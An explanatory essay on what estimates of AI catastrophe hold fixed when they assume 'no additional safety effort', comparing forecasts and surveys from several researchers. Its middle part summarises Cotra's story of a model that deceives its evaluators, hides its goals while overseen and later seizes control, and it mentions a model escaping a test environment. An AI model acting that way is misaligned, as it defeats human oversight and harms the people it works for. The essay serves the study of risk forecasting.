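# What "no additional safety effort" estimates of AI catastrophe hold fixed

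## What must be specified before "no additional safety effort" has a meaning?

Estimates of the risk that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a catastrophe often carry a qualifier such as "by default", "on the current path" or "without additional safety effort". Safety effort is the work, spending, rules and restraint, from any source, that lower the chance of AI catastrophe. Each qualifier refers to a baseline, the course of events against which someone makes an estimate or measures a change. None of the three phrases specifies which baseline the speaker means, and the choice can change the estimate substantially.

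A hypothetical forecaster might put the risk of AI catastrophe at 50% if nobody does anything to prevent it, 30% if safety effort stays at its December 2026 level, and 15% given the effort the forecaster expects. Any of the three would be a truthful answer to a question about "the risk from AI". A newspaper that printed this forecaster's 50% beside a colleague's 15% might therefore report a disagreement that doesn't exist.

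A figure like 15% describes how confident the forecaster is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in *Interpretations of Probability* (2002), distinguishes this graded belief from the support that evidence lends to a claim and from physical tendencies, such as a radium atom's tendency to decay. For asteroid impacts, a forecaster can use records of thousands of small collisions. AI catastrophe has no such record, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that the published numbers are therefore guesses on which governments should not act. If they are right, the numbers deserve little weight, but even a guess has to be about something, and the baseline of "no additional safety effort" is part of what these forecasters are guessing about.

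A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given another. The chance that a fair die lands on 1 is one in six, but given that it landed on an odd number, the chance is one in three, because only three faces remain possible. A conditional probability equals the probability that both things happen divided by the probability of the condition. This division works only if the condition has some chance of being true, and a world in which nobody on Earth does anything about AI safety may have none. It is also unclear whether anyone can describe such a world coherently.

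The forecaster's 15% is a weighted average that includes the 30%. Suppose the forecaster sees a 25% chance that effort stalls, which would make the risk 30%, and a 75% chance that it grows, which would make the risk 10%. The overall risk is then 0.25 × 30% + 0.75 × 10% = 15%. The 15% therefore includes a guess about how people will behave. It could fall next year because AI proved easier to control than expected or because a parliament passed a law, and nobody could tell which from the number alone.

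The 30% is the probability of catastrophe in worlds where safety effort stalls, which may differ from the probability if stalling were imposed. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, had the same problem with a question about a pause in AI development. The forecast from the AI model Opus 5 reflected how a world with a pause comes about, rather than what a pause would do. The company's writer thought the forecast was well reasoned and blamed the question. Safety effort might stall because early systems turn out docile and everyone relaxes, in which case the worlds where it stalls are fairly safe. Or it might stall because governments are preparing for war, which makes those worlds dangerous for reasons that have little to do with safety research. A baseline requires holding effort at a given level, leaving the causes of everything else alone, and working out the resulting risk. Writers on causation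 use P(Y | A) for the probability of Y in cases where A occurs, and P(Y | do(A)) for its probability if somebody sets A.

Stating a condition also helps when a forecast may change what people do. A warning of catastrophe can prompt the effort that prevents it, and the warning then looks mistaken. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) analyzes this problem mathematically. In some such cases no single forecast can be correct, so the paper proposes a set of forecasts, one for each condition. Its example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which projects temperatures under several pollution scenarios. However, events can test only the forecast whose condition comes true, so if safety effort grows, nobody will find out whether the 30% was right.

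"Additional" needs a reference point for much the same reason. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay uses asteroids to illustrate the difficulty. We can estimate the chance that a large asteroid will wipe out humanity while ignoring any human response, because asteroids arrive without human involvement. The chance is lower if we include the response, since people would probably try to divert the asteroid. That lower figure doesn't show that the effort is unnecessary, because it assumes people will make the effort. "No human activity" is a natural reference point for asteroids, but not for AI, which wouldn't exist without human activity. Whoever makes an estimate for AI therefore has to decide which human activities to include.

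### The parts of safety effort

When people think of safety effort, most probably think first of company safety teams, whose researchers study whether a model deceives its users, test it for dangerous abilities and build the systems that monitor it. Holding these teams fixed could mean keeping the same headcount, budget or share of the company's staff. In a fast-growing company, these choices would lead to teams of different sizes within a year.

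Ordinary product debugging is harder to classify. The commenter who brought up asteroids points out that companies work on the controllability and reliability of their systems anyway, because a system that does what its owner wants is a better product. An engineer who stops a coding agent from deleting files without permission may not be thinking about catastrophe, but the fix may still help prevent one. If it lowers the risk, it is safety effort, whatever the motive. But someone who says "no safety effort" may still assume that debugging continues, because no company would stop doing it. Two forecasters who agree about everything else could give very different estimates if only one of them assumes this.

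Laws are hard to hold fixed because a statute that has already passed may impose duties that begin only in two years, and an agency can enforce an unchanged text more or less strictly. Companies' voluntary commitments are looser, since a company can drop its own. A freeze on philanthropic and publicly funded research at universities, nonprofits and government institutes could apply to the money or to the work. These differ because the same sum each year buys less research as salaries rise and more as AI tools speed up each researcher.

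AI systems can also do safety research, so each model that does it better than the last adds to the effort even if no one is hired. If an estimate holds only human labor fixed, the AI contribution can keep growing, possibly until it outweighs the rest of the effort. Holding AI labor fixed too means assuming that companies use their best models for everything except safety.

Reactions to future accidents are easy to overlook because they haven't happened yet. Suppose an AI system shuts down a national power grid. If a baseline holds the amount of safety activity fixed, regulators do nothing new in response. If it holds people's dispositions fixed, meaning how they would respond to each kind of event, the accident prompts whatever response today's institutions would give. Both baselines count as "no change", but they could imply very different risks, especially for anyone who expects small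 disasters to come before large ones.

### Six baselines

The table lists six readings of "no additional safety effort" and similar phrases. In all of them, AI development continues unless the forecaster says otherwise.

| Baseline | Stays fixed | May still change | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero effort | Safety effort, at nothing, for everyone | AI capabilities, investment and use | How dangerous is AI if nobody does anything to reduce the risk? |
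| Frozen effort | Safety effort, at its level on a stated date | AI capabilities, and how well the same effort copes with them | What if safety work stops growing while AI does not? |
| Existing rules | Laws and commitments in force on a stated date, with no new ones | Research, funding, debugging and work by AI systems | How much risk remains without new rules? |
| Trend | The recent rate of growth or decline in safety effort | The level of effort, along that line | Where does the present direction lead? |
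| Excluded group | One named group's contribution, at nothing | Everything that everyone else does | How large is the risk if this group adds nothing? |
| All things considered | Nothing | Everything, weighted by how likely the forecaster thinks it | How likely is catastrophe? |

Zero effort and frozen effort are the easiest to confuse, because "no additional work" can sound like "no work". If effort is frozen, thousands of people may still work in safety research. Freezing the level of effort fixes the amount of work done per year, so knowledge still accumulates, whereas freezing techniques stops the learning as well. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models international restraint on AI, specifies that its pause scenario stops the growth of computing power but lets safety learning continue at its baseline rate. Readers therefore know what is held fixed, whether or not the scenario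 is likely.

An estimate can hold today's techniques fixed. *Yudkowsky on “Don't use p(doom)”* is a forum post about why the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky dislikes "p(doom)", slang for a person's probability of AI catastrophe. One of his complaints is that a useful figure would be conditional on action. The post suggests separating at least two numbers: the risk if someone builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) soon, "under present conditions using present techniques", and the risk all things considered. It treats the difficulty of the problem and how competently humanity will handle it as fairly different matters. A commenter objects that nobody will build superintelligence with present techniques, so the conditional number could drastically overstate the risk. The commenter also expects that some people will quote the conditional number and others will mistake it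 for a prediction about the current trajectory. The number can still help in judging how hard the problem is today, but the objection is a reason to state the condition whenever the number is quoted.

An existing-rules baseline holds laws and commitments fixed, but not the amount of safety work. Companies could triple their safety teams or dissolve them, as long as no existing law or commitment prevented it, so two people who both assume "no new regulation" may expect quite different amounts of safety work. A trend baseline requires a measure and a period. Safety spending may rise every year while shrinking as a share of AI spending, and if the field grew fast for five years and slowly in the sixth, its recent trend depends on which years are counted.

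The excluded-group baseline removes one contributor and assumes the others act as they would in its absence, which may include taking over some of its work. The risk under this baseline can therefore be close to the all-things-considered estimate even if the missing group was large. The all-things-considered estimate holds no part of safety effort fixed. It is in the table because people often read it as if some part were fixed, and treat a forecast that assumes a vigorous response as a reason not to respond.

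### The date, the people and the outcome

An estimate that assumes "no additional safety effort" must specify the date after which effort counts as additional. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) considers how likely an existential catastrophe would be if somebody created superintelligence "today". It distinguishes a world with no alignment work (research on making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend) from one with the limited work that existed in 2022 and one where humanity has invested significant effort. From that paper's starting point, all safety work since 2022 is additional. A forecaster who writes "no additional effort" in December 2026 counts those four years of work as part of the starting point. If the work done in between was useful, the same phrase describes a better-prepared world each time someone repeats it.

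The "today" in that question also moves the arrival of superintelligence up to the present. Freezing safety knowledge in 2026 and letting AI develop until 2036 would be a different exercise, because it would apply old knowledge to systems that the people who produced it had never seen, in a society with ten more years of experience with AI. The length of the freeze also matters, since assuming no growth in safety work for ten years is milder than assuming none for a century.

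The vaguest part of the baseline is often whose effort it excludes. Yudkowsky would rather ask people what minimum policy they think would prevent extinction. A commenter on the post about p(doom) replies, "Whose policy?", and lists candidates including a treaty at the United Nations, American regulators, the leading people at the leading AI companies and a single philanthropic funder. An estimate "without intervention" raises the same problem. It could exclude the efforts of one research community while company engineers, legislators and frightened customers continue theirs, or it could exclude everyone's efforts.

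The outcome must be specified separately from the baseline. Extinction means that no humans survive. AI takeover means that AI systems gain lasting control over humanity against its wishes, though people could live on under it. Existential catastrophe is broader. Toby Ord defines it as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" (quoted in a comment on Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)*, 2024), which would include a permanent human tyranny made possible by AI. Joseph Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), finds the probability of permanent human disempowerment by 2070 less ambiguous than that of existential catastrophe, because the broader term also requires judging how bad the resulting future would be. The outcome also includes a time frame. King's list of meanings for p(doom) includes the chance that AI kills everyone within 5 to 10 years, the chance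 that it does so within 80 to 200 years, and the chance that people die soon after human-level AI arrives.

Another comment on King's essay illustrates the confusion with two imaginary people. Alice gives her p(doom) as 90%, thinking of disempowerment. Bob gives 5%, thinking of extinction, but he also considers disempowerment 95% likely and accepts it for the sake of progress. They agree almost exactly about what will happen, yet leave the conversation believing that they disagree about it. They actually disagree about whether disempowerment would be acceptable, which they never discuss.

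Estimates often state the outcome and the baseline in one phrase. The research group AI Impacts keeps a table, *Quantitative Estimates of AI Risk*, with a column headed "What is Estimated?". One entry reads "AI destroys the world", which gives an outcome but no baseline. Another concerns humanity not surviving the next 50 years "without a major international regulatory effort", which combines an outcome, a time limit and a baseline. Readers can sort the table by probability, but this ranks estimates of different things.

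The choice of outcome also affects how much good a given effort seems to do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates a civilization-scale catastrophe, C, from the existential outcomes, E, that may accompany or follow it:

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

Q is the probability that humanity, given the catastrophe, avoids every existential outcome. The last term covers futures such as a gradual and permanent loss of human control without any single disaster, and a forecaster may drop it only by explicitly assuming that its probability is zero. Suppose that P(C) is 20% and Q is one half, so that catastrophes contribute 10 percentage points of existential risk. New safety work then prevents 8 points' worth of catastrophes, all of which humanity would have recovered from. P(C) falls to 12%, the existential part stays at 10 points, and Q drops to one in six, although nobody is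 less safe. The work has cut the risk of catastrophe by two-fifths without reducing existential risk.

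## Which baselines do published estimates name?

Most published estimates are imprecise because they leave out the date, the people or the outcome. Five forecasters, writing or speaking between 2019 and 2026, did better by each explaining part of what their estimate assumes. The older figures date from when AI systems were far weaker, so as forecasts they are now mainly of historical interest. Their conditions still matter, because people can easily repeat a figure without stating them.

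### Leaving out one group

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), Asya Bergal asks Shah, then a doctoral student working on AI safety at the University of California, Berkeley, how confident he is that "by default things go well, without additional intervention by us doing safety research". Shah answers 80 to 90%. He then worries that 90% is far too confident for something nobody can predict, but decides that it still feels more like 90%. People later cited the interview, which took place in August 2019, as an example of optimism in the field.

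The question doesn't specify an outcome beyond things going well, and "us" could mean the people in the room, their colleagues or everyone who does safety research. Shah clarified some of this near the end of the interview, when he described the scenario he had in mind. In this excluded-group baseline, the AI safety field disappears but its past work remains available. There are also still conscientious AI researchers who were not influenced by effective altruism or the rationalist community, two movements that overlap with the field. He thinks things would still turn out fine because people would notice failures and correct them.

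Later reports of the interview changed the excluded group. AI Impacts' summary gave a roughly 90% chance that, without additional intervention "from current longtermists", advanced AI will not cause human extinction by "adversarially optimizing against humans". Longtermists are people who give great moral weight to the distant future. They overlap with the safety field, but a safety researcher may not care about the distant future, and a longtermist may work in government or grantmaking. Bergal (2019), in *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, dropped the excluded group entirely, shortening the claim to a 90% chance that AI systems "will be safe without additional intervention". A reader could easily take this to mean that AI will probably be safe even if nobody does anything, a claim about the zero-effort baseline that Shah didn't make.

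The three wordings also describe different outcomes. A commenter on the forum version of Bergal's post pointed out a problem with attaching 90% to all of them. If AI has a 90% chance of being safe in every respect, and also a 90% chance of not causing extinction by working against people, then other bad outcomes have almost no chance of happening. Shah replied that the wording about longtermists was the best of the three, and that everything he said in the interview concerned AI systems whose goals conflict with human ones. The 90% therefore doesn't cover people using AI to do harm, or AI making nuclear war more likely by speeding up military decisions. He also asked readers not to take the number too seriously. He might have said 80% or 95% at another time of day or in answer to a slightly different question, though probably not 70% or 99%.

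Shah was confident largely because he expected AI to develop gradually. AI systems would then have smaller failures before they could cause extinction, and researchers could learn from those failures. He told AI Impacts that if AI instead went from below human level to far above it within a week, he would put the chance of doom at 70% or perhaps more.

In a later forum exchange with the researcher Michael Aird, Shah gave an estimate that counts longtermists' work. He put the risk at 1 in 10 if longtermists take no action and, supposing that their action halves it, at 1 in 20 unconditionally. Aird asked whether Shah had to add "no action from longtermists" as a constraint on his picture of the world, and Shah said that he definitely did. He expected longtermists to act, as one of many groups that would argue for caution. He called the 1 in 20 "very made up", even more so than the 1 in 10,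 and thought that a surprisingly large effort by longtermists would lower it only to 3 or 4%. The 1 in 20 is still his all-things-considered estimate for this kind of risk, and it is half the figure implied by the interview.

Shah then raised both estimates because he was pessimistic about worlds in which AI improves suddenly. He added perhaps 5 percentage points to the estimate without longtermists, bringing it to roughly 15%, and perhaps 4 to the unconditional one, bringing it to roughly 9%. The unequal additions imply that he thought longtermists could do less about the risk from sudden progress. He had supposed that their work would remove half of the original 10%, but it would remove only 1 of the 5 points he added.

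Aird remarked that people might have to stop citing Shah as an optimist. Shah answered that people who called him one probably had different background beliefs. He guessed that the median estimate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organization, was around 50%. He thought even 5% would have placed him on the pessimistic side at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Bergal had called Shah's 90% unusually large, but that comparison is valid only if the other researchers were estimating the same thing.

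By December 2025 Shah was head of safety and alignment for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most mental tasks) at Google DeepMind. In an interview that Robert Wiblin recorded that month for 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization, Shah said he knew of no compelling argument that catastrophic misalignment happens "by default". He found it plausible enough to justify a lot of work, but he didn't expect it. Here "default" meant what the arguments would lead a reasonable person to predict, whereas in 2019 it meant a world without one group's future work. Shah's later optimism also relies on ordinary alignment techniques of the kind that Google DeepMind and other companies use. The 2025 interview is therefore not an update to the 90%, because that estimate leaves out the safety field's work and his later view includes it.

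### Counting the expected response

Shah's 10% matches a well-known estimate from *The Precipice* (2020), in which Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI in the next hundred years at 1 in 10. But Shah's figure excludes any further work by longtermists, whereas Ord's includes whatever response he expects from anyone, as well as the chance that nobody builds the dangerous kind of AI. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord broke his number down as a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century, times a 20% chance that humanity then loses control of its future.

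In the exchange with Aird, Shah made a fairer comparison, between Ord's 20%, which assumes that someone develops AGI this century, and his own unconditional 5%, which he said would be very slightly higher on the same assumption. Both figures take longtermists' work into account. Shah and Ord therefore differed by a factor of about four, although they appear to agree if one compares their best-known numbers. Shah thought this difference was not very much, given how uncertain they both were.

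Ord's estimate for all existential risks together, including engineered pandemics and nuclear war, is 1 in 6. He wrote in the book that his estimates "incorporate the possibility that we get our act together" and start taking the risks very seriously. He contrasted this with "business as usual", in which concern about the risks and the resources devoted to them stay at today's levels. That is a frozen-effort baseline, dated to about the time he finished the book. He wrote that his estimates under it would have been "substantially higher", and he compared humanity's situation to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, one of which he expects people to remove before the trigger is pulled. He told Wiblin and colleagues that the risk under business as usual would be about one in three this century.

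Arden Koehler, one of the interviewers, asked whether business as usual meant carrying on roughly as now rather than doing nothing at all. Ord agreed, but said the phrase was quite hard to define. It could mean that trends stay at the same level or that they continue on the same trajectory, and he found it much less clear what an estimate conditional on either would be about. His one-in-three estimate could therefore use either the frozen-effort baseline or the trend baseline.

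Ord made the unconditional figure his main one because of this difficulty, since a plain probability needs no definition of business as usual. He also mentioned a drawback, which is that the figure depends on whether people follow the advice in the book. He thought the one in three might deserve to be the headline, since it roughly measures how much risk humanity could remove with a serious effort.

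Ord expected a response because he thought that, as powerful AI and engineered pathogens came closer, signs of their power would become impossible to ignore and near misses would alarm people. He hoped that those who were already worried could alert others sooner. His one-in-six estimate therefore takes into account how people would react to future accidents.

It is tempting to apply the same doubling to AI alone and say that Ord puts the risk from AI at 1 in 5 under business as usual. He gave the one in three for all the risks together. When he explained the AI figure later in the same interview, he didn't double it. His published numbers are consistent with a wide range of answers. If the risks are independent, a total of 1 in 6 with AI at 10% leaves about 7.4% for everything else, because 0.9 × 0.926 is about five-sixths, the chance of getting through the century. The total could then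 rise to one in three in several ways:

| What the expected response reduces | AI under business as usual | Everything else under business as usual |
|---|---|---|
| Only the other risks | 10% | 26% |
| Every risk by about half | about 20% | about 15% |
| Only the risk from AI | 28% | 7.4% |

Ord expected people to react to AI and engineered pandemics in particular, so he probably had neither the top row nor the bottom row in mind. The middle row is only a guess, though a reasonable one. Its 20% is easy to confuse with another 20% in his account, the risk given that someone builds AI more intelligent than humanity. That second figure already includes the response he expected. If the risk from AI doubles under business as usual while the chance of building such AI stays at 50%, the risk given such AI would be 40%.

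Ord warned that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. Errors of that size would mostly shift both of his totals in the same direction, so the twofold difference between them can still matter. If AI is harder to control than he thought, the one in three and the one in six are both too low, and the first could still be about twice the second.

The outcome Ord is estimating is less clear than his baseline. He told Wiblin and colleagues that he wasn't claiming AI would cause extinction. An AI system that took control might keep people alive because they would be among the most interesting things it had access to, he said, and that would still be an existential catastrophe. Aird, in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* (2020), could not tell which AI catastrophes the 1 in 10 covers. It certainly includes AI systems that seize power for their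 own ends. It may or may not include systems that faithfully serve a tyrant, or a slow handover of decisions in which no system rebels. If it leaves these out, Ord's total for AI would be higher than 1 in 10.

In *The Precipice Revisited* (2024), Ord reviewed what had changed in the four years since the book. He judged that racing between the largest technology companies was bad for safety, that new interest from governments was good, and that the shift from game-playing systems to language models had mixed effects. He found no clear direction for AI risk as a whole and gave no new number. His 1 in 10 estimate already included an expected response, so the international declaration at Bletchley in 2023 and the new national safety institutes should lower it only to the extent that they went beyond what he had expected in 2020. Under a business-as-usual baseline, by contrast, all of that activity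 was additional.

### Stipulating what companies do

Whereas Ord tried to predict how people would respond to the danger, Ajeya Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures* (2022), deliberately set the response aside. In her experience, conversations about the likelihood of AI takeover kept turning into conversations about how people would react to warning signs, or whether anyone would build such dangerous systems at all. She wanted to know what would happen if companies took only basic and obvious precautions. Her answer was that AI takeover is more likely than not if three assumptions hold:

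- "Racing forward": AI companies aggressively try to train the most powerful models they can, and do not pause before those models could defeat all of humanity combined.
- "HFDT scales far": HFDT stands for human feedback on diverse tasks, a method in which a company trains one large model on many kinds of work and rewards it according to people's ratings and other measures of performance. The assumption is that larger models and harder tasks are enough to produce AI that can advance science and technology on its own, with no change in the basic method.
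- "Naive safety effort": companies work hard to make their models behave well in everyday situations, but they are not especially vigilant about takeover and take only the most basic measures against it.

Cotra considered the second assumption plausible enough to examine, though she did not defend it. She adopted the other two as a starting point for discussion, "not because I believe they are true", though this doesn't mean she thought them false. She noted that many safety researchers hoped companies would slow down on reaching a danger zone. She was substantially less optimistic because she expected someone, perhaps an authoritarian government, to race ahead and put pressure on everybody else.

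To show how takeover follows from the assumptions, she tells a story about a fictional company, Magma, and its model, Alex. Magma rewards Alex for doing well on many tasks and for seeming safe to human evaluators. The training turns Alex into a creative planner that understands how its training works. Because the evaluators make systematic mistakes, Alex can sometimes earn more reward by deceiving them than by being honest, and the training reinforces whatever earns reward. While Magma is in control, Alex does best by appearing safe. Later, many copies of Alex run much of the world's research, and people can no longer follow what the copies are doing. Alex then does best by taking control, whether it wants reward or something else it came to want during training.

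The assumption about safety effort also covers what happens after an accident. If Alex tries to seize control and people stop it in time, Magma gives it a large negative reward and carries on. Cotra expects this to make Alex more patient and calculating, so researchers would see fewer warning signs afterwards.

Cotra's condition assumes no restraint, substantial everyday debugging and minimal work on preventing takeover. None of the six baselines matches this exactly. The closest is frozen effort, but she describes the level of effort instead of tying it to a date. For a true frozen-effort estimate, she would have had to find out what companies were doing in 2022. Her argument doesn't depend on how closely her description fits their practice in 2026.

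Other simplifications also make the story more alarming than what she expected. It takes place in the near future, with one giant training run and a sudden leap in the pace of research. In her main forecast, progress was slower and companies improved their models over years of use. She acknowledged that the story leaves much less time to develop safer methods, so it reduces safety effort in a way that the three assumptions don't cover. She thought a more realistic story would lead to the same broad conclusion unless it changed one of the assumptions. A reader who remembers only the second half of her title, "the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover", will mistake a conditional claim for a forecast.

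Much of the apparent conflict between this and Shah's 90% comes from the different conditions they assume. Shah relied on researchers finding and fixing the cause of a failure, though he knew that others expected them to patch the surface problem and redeploy, as Cotra assumes. Someone could believe that takeover is likely if companies behave like Magma, but that the overall risk is low because they probably won't.

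They also disagree about what would follow from the same conditions. Shah told 80,000 Hours that training could easily teach an AI system to deceive people. But he expected companies to train on tasks lasting a week or a month at most, so the natural result would be a system that tries to get a high score over that period. He argued that a motive to take over the world requires much longer-term goals. He knew of no argument that rules out short-term deception growing into such goals, but he didn't think that was the likely outcome. Agreeing on a baseline would not settle this disagreement, because it is about which goals an AI system develops in training.

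Cotra wrote that her colleague Holden Karnofsky would relax her assumptions in later posts by discussing measures against takeover and how likely they were to work. Karnofsky called his approach "nearcasting", which means working out what would happen, and what people should do, if someone developed transformative AI in a world otherwise much like today's. This holds the surrounding world fixed but leaves the level of safety effort open, because the purpose is to find out what a leading company or an outside monitor could usefully do. Nearcasts can assume anything from a very careful company to a careless one, so the word alone doesn't indicate a baseline.

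In *Success without dignity* (2023), Karnofsky did specify the level of effort. He imagined a "minimal-dignity" future in which the communities and research fields focused on existential risk from misaligned AI hardly grow in size or influence, and produce no highly surprising insights. He thought humanity would still have a nontrivial chance of avoiding AI takeover, with some luck. This is a frozen-effort baseline for one group, the safety field, which stays close to its 2023 size rather than vanishing as it does in Shah's scenario. Both scenarios leave companies, governments and customers free to do more.

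It is easier to picture the field's size staying constant than its influence. After a serious accident, a frightened government might start listening to the same few hundred researchers it had ignored, and Karnofsky's condition would fail even if the field hadn't grown. His conclusion is also modest, since a "nontrivial chance" of avoiding takeover rules out near-certain disaster but allows a takeover risk of 30% or 85%.

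### "Do nothing" as the default

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a long scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040, but it would have arrived in 2030 without decisive action by the two governments. The group presents the plan as a recommendation and not a prediction. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes it as a wish list.

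In an interview, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), Kokotajlo went through the options for an American president in the story who has to decide what to do about AI in 2028 or 2029. Plan D stands for "do nothing" or "default". Under it, companies race each other as fast as they can, put AI systems in charge of AI research, and work with the government to build weapons and robot factories before China does. Under Plan C, the country accepts only as many guardrails as it can adopt without losing its lead over China, which means a delay of a few months at most. Plan B adds efforts to hold China back, such as sabotage. Plan S shuts AI development down, and Plan A is the agreement that the authors favor.

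A great deal happens under "do nothing". For example, the government helps put AI in charge of military projects. The authors also wrote short scenarios for Plans B, C and D, in which negotiations with China fail because the United States won't let China check that the United States is keeping its side of a deal. Nobody slows down under Plan D, and Kokotajlo's outline of it doesn't specify how much safety research the companies do while they race. The trend baseline is the closest of the six, since competition continues in its present direction and intensifies.

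The "nothing" baseline starts at the president's decision, so it includes whatever companies and legislators do about safety before 2028. According to 80,000 Hours' summary of the interview, none of the "default paths" to superintelligence are safe. "Default" is ambiguous here, but the plural phrase seems to cover every path on which the great powers fail to agree.

Kokotajlo thinks loss of control over AI is more likely than not under current race conditions. The authors put the chance that governments carry out Plan A, or something like it, at 5 to 20%. Even if governments do, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15%, and that estimate already includes a great deal of additional effort. The plan bans the rapid advances that come from handing AI research to AI systems, and requires companies to publish what they do in their research data centers. It lets other companies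 and countries catch up, and keeps new data centers where a rival could destroy them if the deal collapsed. The plan's pause can continue indefinitely if researchers haven't solved alignment.

Kokotajlo compared the remaining risk to Russian roulette, as Ord had in 2020, and his 15% is close to Ord's 1 in 6. But Ord's figure covers every existential risk over a century, given the response he expected. Kokotajlo's is the risk that would remain if governments adopted the best plan he knows of, which he considers unlikely.

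These numbers also show how far a default estimate can be from an all-things-considered one. If, for illustration, we treat loss of control and total catastrophe as one outcome with a 60% probability in every world without Plan A, then a 20% chance of Plan A makes the overall risk 0.20 × 15% + 0.80 × 60% = 51%. A 5% chance makes it about 58%. Ord expected a response that cut the business-as-usual risk in half. For Kokotajlo, the plan that would help most is so unlikely that including it hardly changes the total. He said in the interview that, all things considered, he does not think people will solve these problems in time.

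Kokotajlo's default allows companies to learn from accidents. His interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, mentioned a recent incident in which an OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and into another company's systems, and asked why OpenAI couldn't fix each such problem as it arose. He replied that some failures stay hidden until it is too late, because a capable AI system that knows it is misaligned can hide this until it no longer needs to. Shah, speaking in 2019, found it strange to think that nobody would catch an AI system deceiving people in some earlier and less harmful case. Both assume that people fix the problems they notice, but they disagree about how much people will notice, so the gap between optimist and pessimist here has little to do with the baseline.

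A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement pointed out that the scenario leaves out the possibility of the American government taking over the AI companies. The commenter argued that by 2028 voters might dislike the companies so much that candidates would compete to propose the most drastic measure. Any default that consists of a short list of plans can leave out a serious possibility in this way. If a government takeover is one, a world without Plan A need not look like Plan D, and it could be safer or more dangerous.

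### The estimates side by side

None of these forecasters gave a figure for a world without any safety effort, although "by default" and "do nothing" both suggest one. The figures differ in both outcome and baseline, so the table does not rank them.

| Estimate | Condition | Figure or claim | Outcome | Nearest baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shah, 2019 interview | The safety field, or longtermists in the later wording, does nothing more; others notice and fix failures | About 10%, later about 15% | Extinction through AI whose goals conflict with ours | Excluded group |
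| Shah, exchange with Aird | None | About 5%, later about 9% | Existential catastrophe from the same kind of AI | All things considered |
| Ord, main estimate | None; counts the response he expects | 1 in 6 in total, 1 in 10 for AI | Existential catastrophe within a century | All things considered |
| Ord, business as usual | Concern and resources stay where they are | About 1 in 3 in total | Existential catastrophe within a century | Frozen effort, though he also mentions trends |
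| Cotra, 2022 | Companies race, HFDT is sufficient, and precautions against takeover are basic | More likely than not | AI takeover | Frozen effort, at a level she describes |
| Karnofsky, 2023 | The field hardly grows and has no surprising insights | Nontrivial chance of avoiding it | AI takeover | Frozen effort, for one group only |
| Kokotajlo, current race, 2026 | Companies and countries keep racing | More likely than not | Loss of control | Trend |
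| Kokotajlo, Plan A, 2026 | The United States and China carry out the plan | About 15% | Total catastrophe | None; it assumes a large new effort |

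## What do surveys assume when they name no baseline?

Most surveys of AI risk ask for a probability without stating a condition. Taken literally, such a question holds nothing fixed, so it calls for an all-things-considered estimate. The hypothetical forecaster who put the risk at 30% if effort stalls and 10% if it grows would have to answer 15%.

Respondents may answer a different question without noticing. Someone asked about "future AI advances" might picture far more capable systems arriving in a world otherwise like today's and report how dangerous that looks, which would be closer to a frozen-effort estimate. An engineer might think only about how hard the technical problem is. A campaigner for more action might silently add "unless we act". The survey then averages these answers as if they addressed the same question.

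### Questions with no condition

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports an AI Impacts survey, conducted in autumn 2023, of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Each participant received one of three similar questions about extinction. The most general asked what probability they put on "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Another added a 100-year time limit, and the third asked about the same outcome caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". Depending on the version, between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents put the chance above 10%. For the general version, which 1,321 people answered, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, raised by a minority who gave very high numbers.

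None of the versions mentions safety effort. The one about control comes closest, since people's ability to control AI depends partly on how much they work on it. But one respondent could treat that ability as a fixed fact about the technology, while another could assume that research will improve it.

Researchers still use the general question. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes putting it to 241 AI models from 33 developers. Each model also had to explain its answer briefly and choose the most likely cause of catastrophe from four categories, but was not asked what safety effort its answer assumed.

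The February 2026 survey for the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on existential risk, also named no baseline. Attendees answered the question, "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" Among the 59 who let the organizers publish their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and the middle half lay between 14% and 50%.

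This question doesn't mention AI. One respondent thought full extinction would be fairly hard to cause and put most of the probability on indirect effects of technology, such as nuclear war after civilization collapses. Others disagreed about whether humanity would count as disempowered if it deliberately handed control to successors who shared its values. Another respondent argued that competition between companies and countries will lead them to build superintelligence, which is a prediction about behavior and so belongs in an all-things-considered estimate. But in the comments the organizers published on this question, no respondent specified how much safety work they expected.

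The summit attendees' median is five times the AI researchers', but the attendees' question covered every cause of catastrophe up to 2100, they answered more than two years later, and most of them had chosen to work on existential risk because they found it alarming. The medians therefore don't show that attendees think AI is five times as dangerous as AI researchers do.

### Surveys that stated a condition

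At least one survey asked the same people for estimates with and without a baseline. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, describe a questionnaire that they sent in August 2020 to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, 75 of whom replied. Their article is about which kinds of catastrophe the researchers found most likely. Clarke gave the overall probabilities in a forum comment:

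| Question about existential catastrophe due to AI | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| At any time, with no condition | 10% | 23% |
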